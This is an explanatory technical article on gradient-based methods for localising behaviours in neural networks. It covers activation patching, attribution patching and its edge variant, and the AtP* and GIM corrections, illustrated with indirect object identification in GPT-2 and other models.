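# Gradient-based localisation of behaviours in neural networks: first-order scores, curvature and cheap baselines

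## Locating a behaviour inside a model, and the cost of testing every part

Gradient-based localisation is a family of methods for estimating which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies the computations inside trained networks. For example, researchers may want to know which parts of a language model lead it to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They can find out by changing one part at a time and measuring how the output changes. Testing every part of a large model this way takes far too long, so most researchers estimate the results from gradients, which a computer can calculate for every part at once.

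### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that remains a common test case, has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately using a few thousand simple units called neurons.

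What ties the layers together is a running sum at each position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It begins as the token's initial vector. Every head and every MLP takes a linear projection of the current sum as input, computes something, and adds its output back. The final sum at a position is therefore

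$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum \text{(head outputs)} + \sum \text{(MLP outputs)}.$$

The model converts this vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. Elhage and colleagues show that running each head in a layer separately and adding the results gives the same answer as the single combined operation that textbooks usually present. This makes it reasonable to score heads one by one.

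A component here means any part that receives a score, whether a head, a neuron, a whole layer's output or a slice of weights. Its activation is the value it produces on a particular input, while weights are numbers fixed by training that stay the same for every input. Changing an activation affects the output directly, through the component's own term in the sum, and indirectly, through the input to every later component that takes in that sum. Each component's own term is easy to read off, but it leaves out the indirect effect, through which early components mostly act.

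### One behaviour, one number, two prompts

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced indirect object identification, the example that much of the field still uses, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A sentence names two people, and one gives something to the other, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy, 79.7%, presumably because a third word such as "the" sometimes gets a higher logit than both names. The same paper gives three reasons for still using the task: the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and earlier work on the mechanism is available for comparison.

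To study a behaviour by experiment, researchers first reduce it to one number, the behaviour metric. For this task they usually use the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56, so the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. A head that raises the logits of all names equally leaves the metric unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a component's contribution counts the same whatever the other components do. If the metric is probability instead, the same two-logit change can shift it by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

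The choice of metric has caused researchers to miss real components. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10, counting from zero), which pushes GPT-2 small towards the wrong name. They missed it when they used probability as the metric, because their altered prompt had already reduced the probability of the right name to 0.03, leaving almost no room for it to fall further. They found the head when they used the logit difference. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a change that simply damages the model can lower the logit of the wrong answer and look like an improvement.

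The second ingredient is a matched pair of inputs, a clean prompt on which the behaviour occurs and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in one controlled respect. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* pairs the sentence above with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the answer is "John". *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for the TransformerLens software library, uses almost the same pair, with "shops" in place of "store". The metric, measured as "Mary" minus "John" for both prompts, is 3.34 on the clean prompt and −3.20 on the corrupted one.

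Most of what a model computes is identical on the two prompts, including whatever makes it expect a name, so it cancels in the comparison. *How to think about activation patching* makes this its central argument. The cancellation also limits what any such experiment can find, because a component that responds to something the two prompts share scores zero. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the giver, they detected one of the three main "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, nearly every variant of the method found all three.

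Some earlier studies corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, which avoids having to write a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda advise against this when a matched sentence is available. The name movers placed 0.58 of their attention on the right name on clean prompts, but with noise they placed 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, which suggests that the noise had broken the mechanism under study.

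### Activation patching, step by step

With a metric and a pair of prompts, the exact experiment on one component, say head 9.9, goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric (3.34 in the "shops" version).
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but when the computation reaches head 9.9, overwrite the head's output with the stored value.
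4. Let the later layers run as usual on the altered sum, and record the metric again.
5. Subtract the first reading from the second.

This procedure is activation patching, and the result is the component's isolated effect. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, with "corr" for the corrupted prompt, it is

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{corr}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big).$$

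Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ the metric, $n$ the component, and "do" marks the forced replacement. If the metric is a logit difference, a negative value means the component supported the behaviour, because replacing its clean value lowered the metric. For scale, replacing everything in the "shops" example would change the metric by −6.54. Kramár and colleagues average the effect over many prompt pairs and rank components by its absolute size.

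Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting a clean value into the corrupted run and measuring how much of the behaviour returns. They usually report the result as a fraction,

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}},$$

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The TransformerLens notebook works this way on eight prompts. Patching the residual stream one layer and one position at a time restores the answer at the second mention of the giver in the early layers, and at the last word from about layer 8 onwards. Other positions contribute essentially nothing. Among the 144 heads only a handful stand out. Early heads such as 3.0 detect the repeated name, middle heads such as 8.6 pass that information to the last position, and late heads such as 9.9 copy the remaining name to the output. This agrees in outline with the circuit that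 Wang and colleagues worked out far more carefully: 26 heads, which make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the part of the model behind a behaviour, and whether it reproduces the behaviour on its own (its faithfulness) needs a separate test.

Noising, which puts corrupted values into the clean run, tests whether the model needs a component's clean value to keep the behaviour. Denoising, which puts clean values into the corrupted run, tests whether that one value is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that depends on A and B. If C needs both A and B to be correct, noising either one breaks the behaviour and so reveals both, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of them, denoising either one restores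 the behaviour and so reveals both, but noising A alone has no effect because B is still correct.

Nanda considers sufficiency the stronger evidence. That may be true for a single early component, but a late one has already received clean inputs from everything before it, so restoring it also restores the earlier components' contributions. Zhang and Nanda denoise, as does the TransformerLens notebook, while Kramár and colleagues use noising, which is also the default in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score the answers of other models. The isolated effect in the formula above is measured by noising, so it can be close to zero for a component that has a working substitute.

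### Activations that carry a behaviour, weights that store it

Patching locates activations on particular inputs. The weights in the same place may not store the behaviour, because information that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. For example, a patch at layer 15 may restore a fact that the weights of layer 5 supplied.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether patching shows where a model stores a fact, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they measured how much of the answer they could recover by restoring the MLP activations around a given layer, then edited the MLP weights at that layer to change the fact. If patching located the storage, edits should have worked best where the patching effect was largest. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the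 correlation between patching effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and including the patching result raised that by 0.1 percentage points.

Editing success is an imprecise measure of where a fact is stored. The edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so an edit can evidently override a fact from layers that never stored it. The experiment therefore doesn't show where GPT-J stores its facts, but it rules out using patching results to choose which weights to edit, and scoring weights requires methods designed for that purpose.

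### What exhaustive testing costs

Each isolated effect requires its own forward pass, one run of the model from input to output. This is trivial for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the count rises quickly when researchers test each token position separately, which they must do to learn where in the sentence a head acts. GPT-2 XL, a larger version with 48 layers, has 1,200 heads, so a 100-token prompt needs 120,000 passes. Testing its neurons would take about 31 million. Kramár and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion neuron positions on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a hundred passes a second, testing them all would take ten months for a single prompt pair, and averaging over a hundred pairs would take a hundred times as long.

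Nanda concedes that one can narrow the search by patching a head at all positions together and then testing individual positions only for the heads that matter, or by starting with whole layers and working down. Even so, mapping large models in detail this way remains impractical, so researchers use gradients.

The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation. If raising one of those numbers by a tiny amount *h* raises the logit difference by 0.5*h*, the slope is 0.5. A backward pass computes the slopes. It starts at the metric and works through the layers in reverse order, using the chain rule of calculus to turn the slopes for each layer's output into slopes for its input. When it reaches the first layer, it has the gradient for every activation in the model. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but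 for localisation researchers leave the weights unchanged and keep the slopes for the activations.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Attribution patching, which multiplies each activation's change between the prompts by its gradient, can therefore estimate every isolated effect with the compute of about four forward passes. For the heads of GPT-2 XL in the example above, Nanda estimates that this reduces compute by a factor of 30,000. But gradient-based estimates are exact only for tiny changes, and patching replaces an activation outright.

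Some estimates will therefore be wrong, and the two kinds of error have very different consequences. Researchers normally take the highest-scoring components and actually patch each one, a step that Kramár and colleagues call verification. A false positive is a component that scores high but has little effect. It wastes one forward pass, after which researchers can discard it. A false negative is a component with a large isolated effect but a low score, so researchers never reach it during verification. If such a neuron is five millionth on the list, finding it by working down the ranking takes five million forward passes, and a researcher would see no reason to continue in the first thousand results.

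## Estimating all effects from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces each exact experiment with a straight-line estimate. Take one component with clean activation $a$ and corrupted activation $a'$, and write $\delta = a' - a$ for the change that a patch makes. Let $f(t)$ be the metric when the activation is $a + t\delta$ and the later layers run as usual. Then $f(0)$ is the metric on the clean run, $f(1)$ is the metric after the patch, and the isolated effect is the difference between them. Taylor's theorem expands that difference as

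$$f(1) - f(0) = f'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0) + \dots$$

Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest. By the chain rule, $f'(0)$ is the dot product of $\delta$ with the gradient of the metric at the clean activation. In the notation of the isolated effect $I(n)$, the estimate is

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{corr}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \, \nabla_n \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big).$$

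A head in GPT-2 small adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream at each position. The formula multiplies the change in each number by its slope and sums the products. The result is exact if the metric changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a'$.

The whole computation takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store every activation and compute the metric.
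3. Run one backward pass from the metric and store the gradient for every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one, multiply by the gradient and sum.

Only the last step, simple arithmetic on stored numbers, repeats for each component. The backward pass must go through the run that the patch would alter. In Nanda's original version, the patch puts clean values into the corrupted run, so the gradient is computed on the corrupted prompt.

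### Why the score needs both factors

Patching a neuron with a steep gradient has no effect if its activation is the same on both prompts, because the patch replaces a number with itself. It is also common for a neuron's activation to change a great deal between the prompts while nothing later in the model uses it for this behaviour. In both cases, the product of the gradient and the change in activation is correctly close to zero.

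Each factor also depends on the arbitrary scale of the neuron's activation. Multiplying the activation by ten and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by ten leaves the model's outputs the same, but makes the activation difference ten times larger and the gradient ten times smaller. The neuron would then rank higher by activation difference alone and lower by gradient alone, but the product of the two would not change.

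Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that the formula is essentially gradient times input with a baseline, an older formula for scoring input words, applied inside the model. Current methods still use it as their basis. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five language models with two newer techniques, both of which multiply an activation difference by a gradient or a substitute for one.

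The second value can also be zero, which requires no corrupted prompt. Nanda also multiplies each attention weight (the share of its attention that a head gives to one earlier token) by its gradient on a single prompt. This estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. The method works on any text and quickly finds many of the important heads for indirect object identification. But it lacks a controlled comparison, so heads that only help the model predict that a name comes next can also score highly.

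### A worked example

Let two components have activations $a$ and $b$, and let the metric be

$$M(a,b) = 3a - a^2 + 2ab.$$

Both activations are 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt. Patching $a$ alone changes the metric from $M(0,0) = 0$ to $M(1,0) = 2$, and patching $b$ alone leaves it at $M(0,1) = 0$. The metric's slope is $3 - 2a + 2b$ with respect to $a$ and $2a$ with respect to $b$. At the clean values, these slopes are 3 and 0.

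| Component | Change in activation | Slope at clean values | Attribution score | Isolated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score for $a$ is too high because the slope falls from 3 to 1 as $a$ moves from 0 to 1, but attribution patching uses a slope of 3 throughout. The score for $b$ is exact because $b$ has no influence while $a$ is 0.

The activation $b$ still matters despite its score of zero. Changing both activations gives $M(1,1) = 4$, twice the sum of the isolated effects, because the term $2ab$ contributes only when both change. Patching in the opposite direction, from (1,1) back towards the clean values, gives exact effects of −4 for $a$ and −2 for $b$, while the gradient estimates are −3 and −2. The zero score therefore correctly estimates the isolated effect of $b$ but is a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

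### When scores add up

Because the score is linear in the activation difference, the scores for the parts of an activation sum to the score for the whole. A head's score across all positions is the sum of its scores at each position, an MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores.

The estimates have this property, but exact effects need not. If $a$ and $b$ in the example were two heads in the same layer, their scores would add up to 3, which is the attribution score for patching both, while the true effect of patching both is 4.

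Scores from different layers shouldn't be added. Suppose an early head affects the metric only through a later head, and patching either one lowers the metric by 1. The gradient at the early head includes its effect through the later one, so both heads score −1. Their sum is −2, but patching both lowers the metric by only 1.

### From components to edges

Component scores show which parts matter, but researchers usually also want to know how those parts connect. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output into another's input. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ gives $v$ the corrupted output of $u$, while every other component still receives the clean one. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, against 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so testing every edge exactly takes a lot of compute even in a small model.

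Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned an idea from Nanda's post into a method for finding circuits, edge attribution patching. With $z_u$ and $z'_u$ for the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, the score of an edge is

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \nabla_{v} \mathcal{L},$$

where $\nabla_v \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$, taken on the clean run. The method scores every edge, ranks them by absolute value and keeps the top $k$ as the circuit.

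One backward pass is enough to score every edge because the input of $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs. Adding a small vector to any term has the same effect as adding it to the total, so all edges into $v$ share one gradient. An attention head has three inputs, each with its own gradient: the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the values, which it copies. By the chain rule, the scores of all the edges leaving a component, including its direct edge to the output, add up to the component's own score.

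On indirect object identification, Nanda used these scores to recover some of the known connections between heads. Head 8.6 receives its strongest inputs through its values from three early heads, including 3.0, which detects the repeated name. It then affects the queries of the late name-copying heads, such as 9.9, and so influences where they attend.

The KL divergence, which researchers often use in exact patching, doesn't work with this method. It measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Without a patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. Every edge would then score zero, so Syed and colleagues used metrics such as the logit difference instead.

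### Why small activations suit the method

In Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small, the estimates matched exact patching well for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, but badly for the whole residual stream. The main reason is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each head and MLP.

A two-number example shows the problem. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 3) on the corrupted one, the model rescales it to length 1, and the metric is the first number minus the second. Patching the whole stream changes the metric from 1 to −1, a true effect of −2. But the gradient of the rescaling step is zero along the stream's current direction, because lengthening or shortening a vector doesn't change the rescaled result. The first number's fall from 3 to 0 lies along that direction, so it adds nothing to the estimate.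 The estimate is therefore −1, all of it from the rise in the second number.

If a single head moves the stream from (3, 0) to (3, 0.3), the true effect is −0.104 and the estimate is −0.1. A head's output is usually small compared with the stream and roughly perpendicular to it, so the rescaling causes little error. Nanda had expected the estimates to be almost perfect for patches to the stream near the last layer, since hardly any computation remains after that point, but found that normalisation made them inaccurate too.

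A whole stream also carries many pieces of information at once. A name-copying head uses its query to determine which name the sentence repeats and its keys to determine where each name stands. A patch that changes both adds a product of the two changes, like the $2ab$ in the example, which a first-order estimate omits. Edges suit the method for the same reason heads do, since patching an edge makes a small change to a single input.

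### How well the estimates match exact patching

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) measured how well attribution patching agrees with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs in eight models. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would mean that the two methods' results are proportional apart from a constant shift.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
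|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Attention outputs do best in six of the eight models, as expected from Nanda's argument. Model size alone does not explain the low values for GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B, since Gemma2-2B is larger than GPT-2 large and reaches 0.94.

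Estimates are often worse for MLP outputs than for the whole residual stream, which is surprising because MLP outputs are smaller. In GPT-2 small, much of the error seems to come from the first MLP, which Nanda describes as an extension of the token embedding, the table of vectors that represent the vocabulary. That vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, and a point halfway between two of them needn't mean anything, so there is little reason to expect a straight line between them to be informative. A bad estimate for one layer can ruin the correlation between estimated and measured effects even if the estimates for the other eleven are fine.

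Correlations across all components also don't show how large the errors are for the most important components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, took the five components with the largest exact effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error on those five was 7% to 69% of the range of the exact effects. It was 15% to 22% on indirect object identification, where they swapped names, and 42% to 69% on factual recall, where they replaced a word with a random token. This is consistent with the method working better for small, well-matched changes, but the task and the type of corruption changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

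The estimates ranked heads more accurately than they measured the size of each head's effect. Zhang and Wang report Kendall rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.72, so the estimates put roughly 68% to 86% of head pairs in the right order. In GPT-2 small, a cut-off at the size of the known indirect object identification circuit recovered 19 of the 20 heads that exact patching ranked highest. Attribution patching underestimated the effect of the missed head, 4.11, by a factor of 4.4. It ranked that head 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th, so checking only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

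### Weak correlation, good circuits

In the first test of edge scores, Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC, an earlier automated search that patches edges exactly and deletes those with little effect. On three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand, they measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest. Edge attribution patching did best on two tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence did best on the third. Yet the edge scores matched exact patching poorly on a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, with an $R^2$ of 0.27.

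$R^2$ depends on the sizes of all the scores, and a few large errors can dominate it, whereas recovering a circuit only requires the right edges to score above the cut-off. For example, if six edges have exact effects of 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and estimates of 1, 9, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the $R^2$ is 0.28. This is almost the same as in the experiment, but the two edges that matter still have the highest estimates.

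Real errors tend to be concentrated in this way. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, and that the method misjudged the same components in the same direction on different prompts. The outliers that Syed and colleagues examined were all edges from the model's embeddings. As they gradually moved such an edge from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose steeply and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the final change.

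Syed and colleagues also fitted a line with a slope of 0.53, and concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That conclusion is doubtful, because scatter alone would produce a slope of about one half. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the estimated and exact scores must have had nearly the same standard deviation.

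Both results can also hold because the benchmark measured agreement with circuits that people had drawn by hand. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect, and a more accurate estimate of exact patching need not agree better with them. Agreement also does not guarantee that a circuit works. Hanna and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with a variant that averages several gradients. Circuits from both methods shared most of their components with reference circuits found by exact interventions, but the variant's circuits were more faithful on many tasks. The success against ACDC shows that the scores are good at finding the right region of a model, which is a weaker result than finding the mechanism.

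### A failure outside language models

Most of this evidence comes from language models on short, templated sentences. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested the method on two robot-control models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. The experiment used 10,000 moments sampled from recorded demonstrations of ten household-style tasks. Wulff and Cangelosi corrupted only the instruction, in five ways: they swapped in synonyms, used more general words, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that were not in the scene, or deleted all the text.

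They patched clean values into the corrupted run after self-attention in each layer of the module that generates movements. Their metric was the training loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the demonstrated movement. They then ran exact patching on a subset of layers and compared the results.

For GR00T N1.7 the estimates closely matched exact patching, with a correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.089 (p = 0.49), indistinguishable from no relationship. The worst errors came from reversed directions. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, while exact patching gave strongly negative effects. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251, which was still not statistically significant, so they explain only part of the mismatch. The estimates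 were also too small in many of the early layers, where the effect of a patch passes through the most computation before it reaches the output.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that some layers of π0.5 respond to directions with a threshold, which a local slope would miss. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 differ in several ways, including how the instruction reaches the movement module, and two models are too few to show which difference matters. The high correlation for GR00T N1.7 is weak evidence about the layers that scored low, where any false negatives would be, because Wulff and Cangelosi used the attribution scores to choose which layers to test exactly.

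## Saturation and cancellation, and changes to the backward pass that reduce them

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of false negatives in attribution patching, using Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In saturation, the patch changes an activation a lot, but the gradient at the starting point is almost zero. In cancellation, a component has two large effects in opposite directions, and a small error in estimating one of them outweighs the net effect. Their corrected method, AtP*, adds a remedy for each. Later methods change the backward pass more extensively, and one of them deliberately estimates something other than the isolated effect.

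### Saturated attention

An attention head takes the dot product of its query at one position with the key at each position it can see. The softmax function turns these attention scores $s_j$ into attention weights $w_j$ that add up to 1:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Patching one key changes only one score for any given query. The weight on that position then depends only on its margin $m$, which is its score minus the logarithm of the sum of $e^{s_k}$ over the other positions. The softmax becomes a sigmoid curve,

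$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}},$$

which is steep near $m = 0$ and almost flat at both ends.

Suppose the margin is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 after the patch. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so a change of −8 gives an estimated fall of 0.020, about one forty-fifth of the true fall of 0.878. If the metric rises by 3 for each unit of attention weight, the patch lowers it by 2.63, while the estimated fall is 0.06.

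A patch from −2 to 6 would not cause this problem. The slope at −2 is 0.105, so the estimated rise is 0.84, close to the true 0.88. The false negative appears when the gradient comes from a run in which the head attends almost entirely to one token, which is likely for a head that reliably picks out the right name or fact.

Kramár and colleagues saw this pattern in Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in and a corrupted version that asks about Beijing. They plotted each component's estimated rank against its true rank. Many of the worst false negatives were queries and keys, and many of these had patches that substantially changed an attention weight.

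### Recomputing the attention weights

The remedy is to calculate the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, AtP* combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, applies the softmax and obtains the weights $w^{\text{patch}}$ that the patch would produce. The estimate is

$$\hat{I}_Q(n) = \big(w^{\text{patch}} - w^{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top} \nabla_w \mathcal{L},$$

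where $\nabla_w \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights on the clean run. In the example above, this gives −0.878 × 3 = −2.63, the correct answer.

Keys take more work because every later position can attend to the same key. Patching one key in a prompt of $T$ tokens can change the weights for up to $T$ queries, and each query has up to $T$ weights. Doing this naively for every key takes on the order of $T^3$ operations. But a patched key changes only one score per query, so the other weights keep their proportions and simply grow or shrink together. If the weight on the patched position goes from $w_t$ to $w'_t$, one query contributes

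$$\frac{w'_t - w_t}{1 - w_t}\Big(g_t - \sum_k w_k g_k\Big),$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient for the weight on position $k$. This needs only $w'_t$, which the sigmoid supplies, and reduces the work to the order of $T^2$. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The fix gives an exact result only for the first step after the patched query or key. Later steps still use a linear approximation, and Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching arises in those steps.

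Neurons can saturate too, since their activation functions are nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by scoring each neuron's value after the activation function. This choice doesn't change the result of exact patching, but it keeps the curvature of that neuron's activation function out of the estimate. For edges that lead into a neuron, they propose estimating the change in the neuron's input and then recomputing its output, as they do with the softmax.

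### When large effects cancel

A component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components can have opposite signs. Suppose patching a neuron in isolation has a direct effect of −5 and an indirect effect of +4.5, for a total of −0.5. If attribution patching overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, it adds −5 to +4.95 and returns −0.05, a tenth of the true total. If it instead underestimated the indirect effect by 10%, it would return −0.95, which verification would correct.

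AtP* reduces this risk with a procedure called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers. On pass $\ell$, it sets the gradient to zero at the output of layer $\ell$. This removes every path through that layer, as if the layer kept its clean output while the patch spread through the rest of the model. GradDrop then averages the sizes of the $L$ estimates:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big| \big(n(x^{\text{corr}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \nabla_n \mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} \Big|,$$

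where $\nabla_n \mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}$ is the gradient with layer $\ell$ dropped. The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the neuron above is in layer 3 of a 24-layer model, and its entire indirect effect goes through layer 10. Dropping layer 10 leaves the direct effect, −5. Dropping layer 3 gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 layers leaves the estimate at −0.05. The score is (5 + 22 × 0.05) / 23 = 0.27, five times the plain estimate. This is still well below the true size of 0.5, but it moves the neuron up the list of candidates to patch. Because the score uses absolute values, it no longer shows whether the neuron supports or opposes the behaviour.

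Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation was the cause by dividing the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. For the three largest neuron false negatives that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0 across all neurons and 0.77 across those with any direct effect. A ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effect cancelled at least 92% of the direct one. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect to cancel. It may have had two indirect effects that cancelled each other through different layers, which GradDrop can also separate, but this ratio can't be used to detect that. Three neurons are also weak evidence of how common the problem is.

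GradDrop needs much more compute than the attention fix. For a model with $L$ layers, it adds $L$ backward passes, or $(L+1)/2$ if the software reuses intermediate results (12.5 for 24 layers). Its benefit also shrinks when researchers average over many prompts, because a component's effects often cancel on some prompts but not others. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single prompt pair. For many prompts, they recommend only the attention fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They also omit GradDrop when scoring edges, because opposing paths already appear as separate edges.

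### Attention that moves to an equivalent token

A gradient can also vanish at the steepest part of the softmax. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens carrying the same information. If one score falls, the softmax moves attention to the other token and the head's output hardly changes, an effect they call attention self-repair.

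The reason is visible in the gradient of the metric with respect to one score:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = w_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_k (g_j - g_k).$$

Each term contains the difference between two positions' contributions. If all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, the differences between them are zero, and the only terms left in the sum involve positions with negligible weight.

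For example, suppose three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0 and contributions of 1, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the head's output is 0.991. Lowering one of the high scores by 4 reduces the output by 0.009, but lowering both by 4 reduces it by 0.324. The gradient with respect to each high score is 0.0045, so the first-order estimate of the reduction from lowering both is only 0.036.

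Recomputing the softmax, as AtP* does, would not find these scores, and neither would exact patching of one score at a time, because each score's isolated effect really is close to zero. The small gradient is a false negative only if we want to measure the scores' combined effect.

Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. They counted a case when the attention pattern was among the most influential, at least two positions had weights above 0.01, and the contributions were nearly equal. The count depends on these thresholds, which they chose only to obtain a countable set. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the summed effects of ablating each alone. This confirms the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often self-repair changes the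 ranking of whole heads.

### Three changes in GIM

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) changes the backward pass in three places and leaves the forward pass unchanged. It uses the resulting gradients in the usual edge formula and takes about as much compute as edge attribution patching.

The change aimed at self-repair recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which means halving all the scores first. In the example, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, so positions that contribute something different have more influence on the sum. With these weights, the gradient formula gives 0.030 for each high score. The predicted fall from changing both is 0.24, much closer to the true 0.324. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature by experiment, and no derivation shows that 2 is right for other models.

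GIM also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant. For the two-number stream that moves from (3, 0) to (0, 3), this corrects the estimate from −1 to the true −2. But if a component only lengthens the stream, from (3, 0) to (3.3, 0), the true effect and the ordinary gradient's estimate are both zero, while the constant divisor gives 0.1. In a geometric analysis, Kramár and colleagues concluded that a constant divisor helps when the patch turns the stream by more than 60 degrees, apart from some unusual cases, and often hurts when the patched stream stays close to the clean one. A constant divisor should therefore suit patches to the whole residual stream better than patches to single heads.

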